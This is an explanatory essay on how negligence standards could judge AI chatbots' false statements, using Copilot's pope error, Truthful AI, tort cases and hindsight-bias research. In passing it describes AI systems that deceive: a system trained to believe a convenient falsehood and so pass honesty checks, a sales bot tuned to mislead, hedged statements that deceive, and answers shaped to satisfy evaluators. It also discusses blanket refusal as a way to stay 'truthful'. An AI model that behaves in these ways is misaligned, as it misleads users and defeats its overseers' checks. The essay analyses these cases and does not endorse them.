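# What counts as a reasonably avoidable falsehood for an AI system

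## What a negligence test for false statements asks

A falsehood is reasonably avoidable if the AI system could have avoided it by taking care that was worth taking. Some proposed rules for AI would penalise only such falsehoods, on the view that no system can be right about everything and that penalising every mistake would be unfair. The idea borrows from negligence law, which holds people responsible for harm they cause through carelessness. Anyone who applies it must choose among possible benchmarks, or standards of performance against which to judge the system's statement.

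On 30 May 2025, the Dutch public broadcaster NOS asked Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, "Who is the Pope?" Copilot replied that the current pope was Francis, and then that Francis had died on 21 April 2025. Leo XIV had succeeded him by then. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) includes the exchange. For this study, the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC and other public broadcasters had journalists grade four chatbots' answers to questions about the news. ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis that week, but didn't give the date of his death. Newer chatbots still get simple facts wrong. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported errors about voting shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

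Most people would immediately say that Copilot should have avoided its answer, but the standard they are judging it by is harder to identify.

### The definition of a negligent falsehood

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false", where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this when the statement was made. An evaluator therefore has to establish both that the statement was unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time.

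Evans and colleagues base their definition on how likely a statement is to be false, not on whether it is false, because the people who check it do not always know the truth. Their full term is "negligent suspected-falsehood", which they shorten for convenience. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the setting and on how the system phrased its claim. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail the test if the system made it with far more confidence than it deserved. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient flatly that two drugs are safe together when the evidence makes this only somewhat more probable than not. The flat assurance could be unacceptable, while a hedged version might pass. Oddly, a statement can fail the test and later turn out to be true. Evans and colleagues accept this and suggest that evaluators could then lift the penalty.

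The test includes feasibility to make it fair. A penalty would punish bad luck if all the information at the time suggested the statement was true, or if no AI of the period was sophisticated enough to catch the mistake. Evaluators should therefore consider what information the system had access to, how well AI of the period could understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in the field. An assistant that named Francis as pope in the first minutes after his death, before any outlet had reported it, would have stated a falsehood without being negligent.

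Copilot's error is much harder to excuse than ChatGPT's or Gemini's. Its second sentence contained the fact that refuted its first, so it can't be excused for missing information. The remaining question is whether one could expect an AI system in May 2025 to be able to notice that a man who died in April is not the current pope. The ChatGPT and Gemini answers contain no such contradiction, so to judge them an evaluator would want to know what each system had found, or could easily have found, before it replied.

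All of this concerns truthfulness, which Evans and colleagues distinguish from honesty. An honest system states only what it believes, and a truthful system states only what is true. In their notation, for every statement S:

- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)

They prefer to build a standard on truthfulness because nobody has an agreed method for finding out what an AI system believes, or whether it has beliefs at all. Copilot asserted both that Francis was pope and that he was dead, so an examiner of its honesty would have to decide which of these it "believed". A company spokesperson may also sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false, in which case the company has arguably lied although she has not. An AI product assembled from many interacting parts could produce the same result without any identifiable part lying. Finally, a developer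 who rewarded a system both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood might end up with a system that believed the falsehood, and so passed every honesty check while still misleading people.

Under a negligence test, evaluators should disregard why the system made the statement. Human law and custom treat a lie as worse than a blunder because the liar intends to deceive. A chatbot's intention may be impossible to discover, and the listener is equally misinformed either way. A standard that covers every falsehood the system could feasibly have recognised includes recognisable lies as well as blunders, so evaluators don't have to tell them apart.

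A test that ignores motive treats a sales bot whose developer tuned it to mislead customers the same as an encyclopaedic assistant that made a mistake, and many people will feel that the sales bot deserves worse. Evans and colleagues allow that later, more complex standards might consider whether an untruth was motivated. Their reasons for leaving motive out are practical, and would be weaker if researchers found a reliable way to infer a system's aims from its inner workings.

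### Negligence in law and the reasonable person

Negligence is the main legal theory courts apply to accidents. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) lists what an injured person must usually prove in an American court: that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the damage, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. A defendant who acted reasonably will generally owe nothing, even if the injury was serious.

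Courts can apply this scheme to a chatbot's words with little change. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. He had to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance, and resulting damage. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the airline could not be responsible for its errors, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

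The test in *Truthful AI* is narrower. It keeps the law's idea of breach, meaning a failure to be careful enough, but drops most of the other elements. Copilot's answer can count as a negligent falsehood even if nobody relied on it or lost anything by it. Evans and colleagues considered a standard against damaging falsehoods but rejected it because tracing harm from a statement through later events is difficult and expensive, and because some victims never find out they were deceived.

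Courts decide whether someone was negligent by imagining a reasonable person. In 1856, the English judge Baron Alderson classically defined negligence as doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not do, or failing to do what such a man would do. A jury compares the defendant's conduct with what this imaginary person would have done in the same circumstances, regardless of how hard the defendant was trying.

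The leading illustration is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which the Court of Common Pleas decided in 1837. Menlove had built a hay rick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages belonging to Vaughan. Damp or badly stacked hay can ferment and ignite by itself. People discussed the danger as soon as the rick was up, and Menlove was warned repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he replied that "he would chance it". He cut a sort of chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The rick burst into flames, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then to the cottages, which it destroyed.

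The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to be as cautious as a prudent man would have been, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted in good faith and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest order of intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal refused. He said that liability based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and too vague to be a rule, whereas juries had always been able to decide whether a person had taken ordinary care.

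The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, made the same point in 1881 with the example of a man who is born "hasty and awkward" and is always having accidents. Holmes wrote that Heaven may make allowances for the man, but his neighbours suffer from his slips as much as if they came from guilty neglect, so they require him to meet their standard at his own risk.

One reason for this severity is ease of proof. Holmes thought it impossible to measure a man's powers and limitations precisely, whereas a court can establish what he did and compare it with what people ordinarily do. Another reason is deterrence. Abbott describes reducing accidents as one of the central aims of tort law, which shifts losses from victims onto those who caused them. If poor judgment were an excuse, defendants would have less reason to improve theirs and some reason to exaggerate its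 weakness. Menlove's lawyers may have exaggerated his. One of the judges took the remark about chancing it as a sign that he had his insurance in mind, in which case the "best judgment" plea would have concealed a calculated risk with his neighbour's property.

Neighbours are also entitled to expect a normal level of care from one another, and it would be strange for that entitlement to shrink because one of them is stupid. Vaughan had no say in who farmed the next field, and the loss of his cottages was the same whether the farmer was stupid or clever.

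Holmes allowed exceptions for a distinct incapacity that everyone can recognise. A blind man need not take precautions that require eyesight, although he must take his blindness into account when deciding what to do, and a very young child need only take as much care as such a child can. Holmes also expected definite rules to replace the general formula over time. Once there is a rule about which side of the road to drive on, a court can often start with where the carriage was, and consider more broadly whether the driver was prudent only in unusual cases.

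It is debatable how far the reasons for an external measure apply to AI. The argument from proof looks weaker, since an engineer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, which no one could do with Menlove. The neighbour's claim seems to merit the same respect as before. Someone who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's answer is no better off for learning that the model was weak. But the reasonable person is a human figure, and jurors know roughly what to expect of humans because they are human themselves. They have no comparable sense of ordinary prudence in a machine that can summarise a treaty in seconds but also name a dead man as the current pope.

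### Strict liability, and three possible benchmarks

Avoidability matters only because the test is negligence. Under strict liability, which Abbott describes as liability without fault, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A company that takes every reasonable precaution before dusting crops may still have to compensate a bystander injured by the dust. If legislators applied such a rule to chatbots, Copilot's operator would be liable for any harm the false sentence caused, and a court would not need to ask whether any system could have done better.

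The line between strict liability and negligence is less clear in practice. American courts hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but manufacturers often defend themselves by showing that they designed the product reasonably, so the dispute is still partly about care. Abbott thinks that suppliers of autonomous machines probably face strict liability under existing law. He would apply negligence instead where the machine is safer than a reasonable person, and would eventually hold people to the standard of a "reasonable computer" too.

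To apply a negligence test to an AI system, evaluators must choose a replacement for the reasonable person. Under a fixed standard, they set one level of care in advance for every system doing a given job. Any news assistant, for example, might have to name the holder of a major office correctly, whatever model it ran on. Under a model-relative standard, they set the level by what the particular model could do, so they ask whether that version of Copilot could have connected the name with the date of death. Under a state-of-the-art standard, they set the level by what other current systems can do, and it rises as those systems improve.

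The choice can change the verdict even in this simple case. ChatGPT and Gemini made the same mistake in the same week, which might help Copilot if it is judged against its rivals but would not help if it is judged by a rule fixed beforehand. The definition in *Truthful AI* is closer to a state-of-the-art standard, since it refers to what contemporary AI could recognise, although it also takes into account the information available to the particular system.

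Under any benchmark, a system can avoid every falsehood by saying nothing. Evans and colleagues point out that such a system is trivially truthful, and their standard almost never obliges a system to speak. A system can decline to answer, or it can answer and say that it is unsure, which makes any error less severe. The chatbots in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier round of BBC research.

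Every one of their errors was therefore avoidable in the literal sense. The fire in Shropshire was too, because Menlove could have stacked no hay, yet the judges did not suggest that he should have given up making hay. The test depends mainly on the word "reasonably", and staying silent withholds useful answers. Copilot could have avoided its error by refusing the question, but it could also have checked its first sentence against its second, which would have taken almost no effort. Refusing every question on which some mistake is possible would leave users with very little, so an evaluator who calls a falsehood reasonably avoidable has to say which precaution the system should have taken.

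## Establishing what was said, who is judged and what could be known

Before evaluators apply any benchmark, they have to settle what the system claimed, whether the claim was unacceptably likely to be false, what the system could have known at the time, and whose carelessness was at fault. The order matters because an evaluator who misreads the claim will then check the wrong thing.

### What the system claimed

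"Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues use this sentence to show why interpretation has to come before any check for truth. They would have evaluators weight each plausible reading by how likely a listener was to take it that way, since the standard exists to protect listeners from deception. Each reading also gets an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and the verdict depends on the weighted sum:

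score = (weight of reading 1 × its accuracy) + (weight of reading 2 × its accuracy) + …

If nine listeners in ten would understand "biggest" as "tallest", the sentence scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If a chatbot said the same sentence to geologists who had been comparing mountains by volume, the weights might be reversed and the score would be 0.1.

Most answers contain more than one claim. Someone who says that it will rain in New York and stay dry in San Francisco has made two forecasts. Evaluators should check each claim separately, so that they don't overlook a false one among true ones, but they should still read it in light of the earlier claims. For example, the contradiction between Copilot's two sentences about the pope is visible only when they are read together.

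Evans and colleagues suggest that the people who interpret a statement should work separately from those who judge its truth. Evaluators would then all judge the same claim, and outsiders could see which decision was made at which step. In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter gave an example of inconsistent interpretation, complaining that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had read Donald Trump literally and Joe Biden loosely when rating their statements. Trump had said there were no guns "whatsoever", and Biden had said that certain people "cannot spread" the coronavirus to you. Both are universal claims if taken literally, but both could loosely mean "hardly any". Another participant thought Trump deserved a somewhat larger penalty because "whatsoever" signals that the words are meant literally. A further reply held that "cannot" is the stronger word: a person who says she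 will not go to Liverpool this year is probably right, but she would probably be wrong to say she cannot go. If careful readers disagree this much about single words, evaluators would do better to ask a sample of listeners what a statement means than to rely on their own interpretation.

The confidence of a statement is also part of what it claims. A system might say that it has considered all the evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. Although this is a probability, it is a very confident statement because it implies that no other source would change the figure. An unconfident statement would encourage the listener to consult other sources. Evaluators could fault the system's claim whether they thought 72% was too high or too low.

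Some hedges should do little to change what a system is taken to have claimed. "I think the sun is bright today" could be a report about the system's own state, which nobody can check without a reliable way to read its inner workings. Evans and colleagues would treat it as a claim about the sun unless the system had clearly ruled that reading out, since adding "I think" would otherwise exempt almost any statement. Caveats also apply only for a limited time. A system that announces a story may say false things within the story, but the announcement doesn't excuse false statements a week later. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is an even weaker hedge because it applies equally to every sentence, although such disclaimers helped OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*.

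### Whether the claim was unacceptably likely to be false

Evans and colleagues call the procedure for deciding this the ground truth process. The evaluators could be a panel of experts, a decentralised body like Wikipedia or a prediction market, or people working with AI. They may use everything known when they decide, including facts that emerged after the system made its statement. Full investigations are expensive, so cheap software could check mildly suspicious statements by predicting what a full investigation would find. This would leave money for expert advisers, or a jury with time to learn the subject, in the few cases that remain uncertain.

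Many statements are easy to check. For others, evaluators can at least agree on a probability. For example, they can compare a weather forecast for a particular day next year with the usual weather at that time of year. Statements are difficult to judge when informed people confidently disagree about them and nobody is making an obvious error, as in the debate over whether minimum wages reduce employment.

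On these questions, Evans and colleagues suggest faulting overconfident claims and allowing adequately hedged ones. A system would fail if it flatly denied that high minimum wages affect employment. It could say that the effect seems small in most places if it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it if it mentioned that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues are this permissive because evaluators may themselves be wrong about supposedly settled questions. A system could also avoid taking sides and report what surveys of economists have found, which evaluators can check.

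One risk is that developers would surround every sentence with caveats, much as companies attach long terms of service to their products. Evans and colleagues expect developers to avoid this because it would irritate users. They worry more that a skilled system could use hedged statements to deceive some people, and they suggest requiring such a system to say what the consensus is whenever it departs from it.

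People also often disagree about whether a question is controversial, as the commenter who criticised PolitiFact pointed out, since partisans may regard the other side's disagreement as bad faith. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled mainly when the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly agree. This helps, but people can still argue about who has investigated thoroughly. Hedging can also mislead. If a system known for its medical knowledge says it has "no idea" whether a common drug is safe, listeners may conclude that something is wrong with the drug. Hedging is probably a more reliable way for a system to avoid penalties than to keep listeners from forming false beliefs.

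Critics of the whole approach object that evaluators can test only whether they find a statement credible, not whether it is true. Developers would therefore train their systems to satisfy the evaluators. This would usually make the systems more truthful too, but not when almost everyone holds a false belief they would hate to give up. Evaluators would then penalise a system that stated the truth and pass competitors that repeated the false belief.

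Evans and colleagues mention a public health agency that wants its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. The same commenter noted that during the pandemic, social media platforms suppressed or labelled statements that contradicted the World Health Organization or local health authorities, which were often mistaken. Evaluators who deferred to those authorities could have ruled against the agency.

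Evans and colleagues already concede part of this objection by proposing to penalise suspected falsehoods. They would also make many rulings provisional and have evaluators keep re-examining them, even if no one made a similar statement again. The system's developer could submit evidence, and evaluators would publish detailed reasons in at least some cases. Someone replying in the online discussion added that people should compare fact-checkers' whole record with that of the alternatives, because any institution will make some memorable mistakes. Chatbots also make false statements about many matters that no one disputes.

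These replies seem adequate where evaluators are honest and the evidence eventually changes their minds. They can't undo the harm done while a correct warning was forbidden, but the agency could have issued a hedged warning all along. They help little when the evaluators never give up an illusion.

Evaluators also need to understand a topic at least as well as the systems they judge. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but that assumption is no longer safe. If evaluators penalise every claim they can't verify, users lose access to the system's superior knowledge, but if they accept such claims, the system can lie freely. The proposed solution is to have trusted AI systems check the others, or to verify how developers trained those systems.

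### What could be known at the time

Evaluators may use later discoveries to establish the ground truth but not to judge whether the system was negligent, so they have to work out what information it had or could have had at the time. Information in the conversation is the easiest to assess. If a user pastes in a contract with a notice period of 30 days and the assistant says 60, it had the information it needed to answer correctly. Evans and colleagues also count information the system could easily have accessed. For a chatbot with web search, this presumably includes what an ordinary query would have returned, but not a document in an archive that the chatbot couldn't open.

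They go further and include information that a developer or owner should reasonably have supplied. An airline knows its own bereavement fares, so if it puts a chatbot on its website without them, it should plausibly be as responsible for a wrong answer as if the chatbot had "knowingly" given it. The same reasoning applies to knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which models' training data end. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) describes how an otherwise capable model can fluently apply outdated medical guidance. The model could not have learned of guidance issued after its cutoff, but the cutoff is a poor excuse for its developer, who knew the date, or for a hospital using the model, which could have given it the current guidelines.

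Sometimes a system should notice that it lacks information. Evans and colleagues, who were in Oxford, report that the language model GPT-3 answered the question "Where is the closest supermarket?" with the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. The model had no information about their location, but the question obviously can't be answered without one, so it could have asked where they were.

Evaluators who know how things turned out tend to exaggerate what others could have known. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave 76 Stanford students a case about a city that had built a drawbridge. Employing an operator over the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Some students heard the evidence at a simulated planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% wanted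 to hire the operator. The others heard essentially the same evidence at a simulated trial after a flood, and 57% held the city liable for not having hired one. In one version of the trial, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference. With the warning, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% without it.

The students decided alone and were not typical jurors, but professional judges make the same mistake. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case and told only some of them the outcome. The judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often, according to *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Palo Alto University's summary of the 2016 study.

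Search engines can introduce hindsight too. To find out what a chatbot could have found in March, an evaluator might repeat the search with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 393 questions from a forecasting website whose answers had since become known. For 71% of the questions, Google's filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some old pages had been updated, including one that gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. In another case, a 2016 article appeared beside a link to news from 2023. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*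 (2025) describes a search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, that returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College, a subject with no special connection to that date until the events of 2021.

Leaks like these could make an innocent error look careless. El Lahib and colleagues measured their effect on a model's forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The score improved from 0.24 with clean pages to 0.11 with pages that contained strong leaks. They recommend using frozen, time-stamped copies of the web. Investigating quickly also helps, because about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

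Evaluators can't rely on an AI assistant to ignore later information, either. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) told models to suppose it was some past date and asked for the exact date of a later, unpredictable event. They counted only events whose dates the model knew. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, gave the correct date 67% of the time when the supposed date was a week before the event, and 12% when it was a year before. An explicit instruction not to use later information reduced these figures to 38% and 3.5%. Newer models may do better, but the one-week result is worrying because a dispute about negligence can easily depend on whether some piece of news was out that week. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to check each claim in a model's reasoning for later information and give most weight to the claims that affected its conclusion.

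The summary from Palo Alto University discusses two methods for human evaluators. One has them work out how the same facts could have led to a different outcome, and the other gives expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had. The second method would suit AI statements well. The people who decide whether a statement was likely to be false need the later facts, but those who decide what the system could have known do not. Separate groups could make these two decisions, and the second group could review a mix of true and false statements so that its members couldn't assume each one was a mistake. This wouldn't work for errors that had been in the news.

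### Whose care is judged

The finding of negligence concerns the system's statement. Evaluators can decide that Copilot should have noticed its contradiction without knowing whether the fault lay in the model, its search tool or the way Microsoft combined them. Abbott similarly wants courts to examine what a machine did instead of how its makers designed it. But a chatbot can't pay a fine, so someone must also decide which people or companies are responsible.

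Evans and colleagues distinguish three causes of falsehoods. One is that the developer built a system that isn't robustly aimed at making true statements. When researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it predicted seven years of bad luck. OpenAI had trained it to imitate human writing, in which this superstition is common, and nobody had misled it during the conversation.

The deployer, whom Evans and colleagues call the principal, may instead have caused an otherwise reliable system to say something false. Suppose a shop uses a good model to sell hats and tells it that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The assistant repeats the claim to customers. The shop can't excuse this by saying its assistant was misinformed, because a deployer or developer that gives a system misleading information is itself at fault.

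A falsehood may also come from an outside source. If an election office publishes the wrong closing time for a polling station and a chatbot repeats it, the chatbot's statement is not negligent, because it was reasonable to rely on the office. No one should be penalised for that statement. If the closing time came from an anonymous post, relying on it was careless, and the developer or deployer is responsible. If the source is another AI system, that system may itself have stated a negligent falsehood.

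Developers and deployers will often both have contributed to a falsehood. Evans and colleagues would consider which failure was mostly to blame, the terms of the standard, and possibly any agreement between the two. An article in JOLT Digest, from Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, considers what it would take for the human operator, the deployer and the developer each to prevent a foreseeable risk. Suppose a newspaper switches off a chatbot's web search to save money, and the chatbot then gives readers old news as current. If the developer had clearly stated when the training data ended, the newspaper is mainly at fault, since it could have prevented the error by leaving the search on. If the developer had advertised the model as up to date even without search, the developer would bear much of the responsibility.

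## Using one fixed standard for all systems

Once evaluators know what a system claimed and what it could have known, they need a standard for judging the statement. The simplest option is one fixed standard for all systems. A pharmacy chatbot running on a small, cheap model would then have to be as careful about doses as one running on the best model available.

A regulator could define that level as the care of a competent person in the job. Evaluators would then ask whether a competent pharmacist would have said the same thing. A regulator or certifier could instead set a numerical limit, such as one wrong dose per 10,000 answers, and test systems against it. In *Position*, Rane (2024) illustrates the same choice with driving. A law can forbid excessive speed in bad weather, which leaves room for judgment, or it can forbid driving faster than 25 miles an hour.

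### The care of a competent person

The idea of holding software to a human level of care predates chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) cites Gerstner, a legal writer, on expert systems, which are programs that encode specialist knowledge. Gerstner thought the seller of such a program should owe customers the care of an expert, or at least of a professional.

Rane extends the idea to any AI that works where human behaviour has set the norm. Society already uses the reasonable person standard to govern the behaviour these models imitate, and people mostly meet it without a written list of rules. Rane therefore wants AI researchers to make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal when they build and test models, rather than leave it to courts after something has gone wrong.

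A reasonable person can be more careful than the average person. Rane points out that a reasonable driver would not text at the wheel, even though an average driver may occasionally do so. Similarly, evaluators could call an invented precedent careless even if every legal chatbot on the market sometimes invented one, because no competent lawyer would.

Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that departs further from the human model. She argues that the law is inconsistent because courts judge a doctor's conduct in giving a wrong diagnosis, but have traditionally treated a program that gives the same diagnosis as a mere tool, under different rules. She would judge both for reasonableness. She concludes that the concept generally suits self-learning algorithms if the test accounts for how their decisions differ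 from human ones. The test should also promote safety and compensate victims without discouraging useful technology.

In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) separates ordinary products from "thinking algorithms". She draws the line by considering which of the reasons for products liability apply to a program, rather than how autonomous it is. To do this, she uses a model of decision-making called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act). A program may gather information, analyse it, choose between options, or do several of these things.

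The same stages help show where the carelessness behind a false statement occurred. If a chatbot's search had returned nothing about the new pope, the chatbot would have failed at observation. Copilot included the date of Francis's death in its answer, so it failed later, when it had to work out what that date implied.

Rane's approach and Chagal-Feferkorn's could lead to different verdicts. Suppose a pharmacist and a chatbot both overlook a warning on page 40 of a manufacturer's leaflet. A busy pharmacist might reasonably have relied on the summary. A test adapted to algorithms could require the chatbot to have read all 40 pages, since this would have taken it a few seconds.

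### A numerical error limit

Regulators already set numerical limits for some machines that make factual judgments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on verifying identities online, which cover fingerprint and face scanners. A match on one of these scanners is in effect a claim that the user is the account holder. The scanner's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Biometric Update's *NIST intros new changes to federal system authentication guidelines* reports that an earlier version limited this rate to 1 in 1,000. NIST tightened the limit to 1 in 10,000 while drafting the next revision, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST published the final version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in July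 2025.

A scanner can achieve a perfect false match rate by rejecting everyone, much as a chatbot can avoid all falsehoods by refusing every question. To prevent this, the earlier guidelines also required an equal error rate of 1 in 1,000 or better. This is the error rate at the setting where a scanner wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, and it can be low only if the scanner can tell people apart. A limit on chatbots' falsehoods would need a similar second requirement, such as a maximum rate of needless refusals.

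Errors are harder to count in a chatbot's answers than in fingerprint matches. China's basic safety requirements for generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), define a "sampling qualified rate", the share of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed safety risks. A falsehood would lower this rate only if it fell under one of those risks. China's later national standard on the same subject, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 but is recommended rather than compulsory.

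Even a well-defined limit doesn't settle whether a particular falsehood was negligent. A chatbot that answers 50 million questions a day with one error per 10,000 makes 5,000 false statements daily. Some may be mistakes that nobody could have caught, and others may be as obvious as Copilot's. If regulators treat compliance as a complete defence, people misled by the obvious mistakes have no grounds for complaint. If they treat it as a minimum, evaluators still have to judge each disputed statement against some other benchmark.

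Under English law, too, carelessness is not readily inferred from averages. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that a professional does not necessarily breach the duty of care by failing to use or follow an AI device with a better record than human experts, because the professional may not have been able to know that the device was right. A finding of negligence depends on what could be known in the particular case, and an error rate only describes a series of cases as a whole.

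Courts have also resisted putting numbers on reasonableness. Rane recounts *McCullough v. State* (1983), in which a Nevada trial judge told the jury that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision and called the concept "inherently qualitative". The case concerned proof of guilt, not care, so it doesn't rule out error limits for machines. But *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) describes a similar temptation to reduce the reasonable person to a formula such as averageness. A regulator who set the limit at the average error rate of existing chatbots would make that mistake, since that rate may reflect too little care.

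### Why a fixed bar is attractive

A fixed standard lets developers know before release what the law will expect of them. This advantage is greatest for a numerical limit, which developers can test against directly. A standard based on the care a competent person would take is less definite. Tobia et al. (2025) propose that "reasonable" has a common core, and ran a cross-cultural study to test this, though many legal theorists think the word is vague and has no such core even within American law. If Tobia et al. are right, a developer that sells one chatbot in many countries can expect evaluators to start from similar ideas, though they may still disagree about hard cases.

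Rane takes the small number of disputes that reach court as a sign that people's shared sense of reasonableness works. The small number is weak evidence for this, because people also drop good claims when suing would cost more than they could recover. It is better evidence that people can usually follow such a standard in daily life without legal advice.

A fixed standard also gives listeners equal protection. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds usually can't tell which model produced the answer, so they can't trust it less when the model is weak. Contract law protects listeners in a comparable way. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), which Rane discusses, an employee said he would leave unless his employer renewed his contract. The company's president replied "go ahead, you're all right" and later said he had never meant to renew it. The court held the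 company to what a reasonable listener would have understood. Embry couldn't see the president's private intention, just as a customer can't see the limits of a chatbot's model.

Finally, a fixed standard gives developers no reason to keep a system weak. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the defendant couldn't excuse himself by pleading poor judgment, and Rane applies the same reasoning to models with a history of erratic behaviour. A developer who knows that its model invents things can't use this as an excuse when the model does so again.

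This severity seems unfair if the system could not have recognised its mistake. It is also hard to reconcile with the feasibility condition in *Truthful AI*, since a statement could fall short of a high fixed standard even though no AI of the period would have caught the error. The best defence of a fixed standard is that someone chose to give the system the job. The owner of a weak pharmacy chatbot may be unable to make it answer questions about drug interactions correctly, but could have set it up to refer those questions to a pharmacist.

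Rane supports this defence with *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949). A company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the burning rat, but the court held the company liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline there. Similarly, a developer may be unable to predict which falsehoods its model will produce but can predict that it will produce some.

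If general foreseeability alone were enough, every chatbot falsehood would be negligent, because every chatbot foreseeably makes some false statements. The test would then become strict liability. The novelty company had also done something specific that a careful company would not have done. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a lapse such as not checking drug names against a database.

### Where human and machine errors differ

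Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, says that holding AI to a human standard would set "too low of a bar" because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. He prefers a baseline that combines human and AI performance. A competent paralegal who checks 300 citations by hand might reasonably miss one, but if a program with access to the court records can check all 300 in a minute, its developer has little excuse for the same omission.

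Rane partly accepts this. In discussing the algorithms that police use, she calls human reasonableness "only a lower bound" and says the algorithms should ideally face many more restrictions. Some falsehoods are thus clearly avoidable by a human standard, such as citing an invented precedent or saying that a dead pope is still in office. But the fact that a competent person might have made the same mistake doesn't show that the system couldn't have avoided it.

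Machines also fail at things that people find easy. Rane argues that researchers should study the types of mistakes machines make as well as the number, and ask whether a person could understand each mistake, work around it and limit the damage. She mentions two lawyers whom a Manhattan judge fined for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer who relies on a colleague expects an occasional wrong date or page number, and checks for those. A detailed citation to a nonexistent case is more dangerous because few lawyers would have thought to check for one.

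Evaluators can handle such errors fairly well under the competent-person standard, because they can fault a mistake that no competent person would make even if the system is otherwise excellent. A single numerical limit is poorly suited to these errors because it counts a wrong page number and an invented case as one error each. Regulators could weight errors by seriousness, but they would then have to agree on the weights.

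An average can also hide whom the errors affect. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reject "safer than a human driver" as a sufficient test for automated cars. A like-for-like human baseline is hard to construct, and a car can lower the total risk while shifting some of it to other people.

An AI system can meet a single limit on its overall error rate and still serve some people worse than before. Suppose a public helpline's human staff give wrong answers to 4% of callers, whatever language the callers speak. A chatbot replaces the staff and is wrong for 1% of English speakers, who make up nine-tenths of callers, and for 10% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, less than half the old rate. It would meet a 2% limit, although callers who don't speak English now get wrong answers two and a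 half times as often as before. Separate limits for each group would reveal the problem but would require more testing.

### Changing the bar by domain and over time

Defenders of a fixed standard can answer many of these objections by setting different bars for different domains. For example, a chatbot that recommends films could be held to a lower standard of accuracy than one that recommends drug doses. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi makes a related proposal that courts hold the people who build AI to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on baseline standards. Where the work depends on contested judgment, courts would instead apply a professional standard, which tolerates a range of accepted practices.

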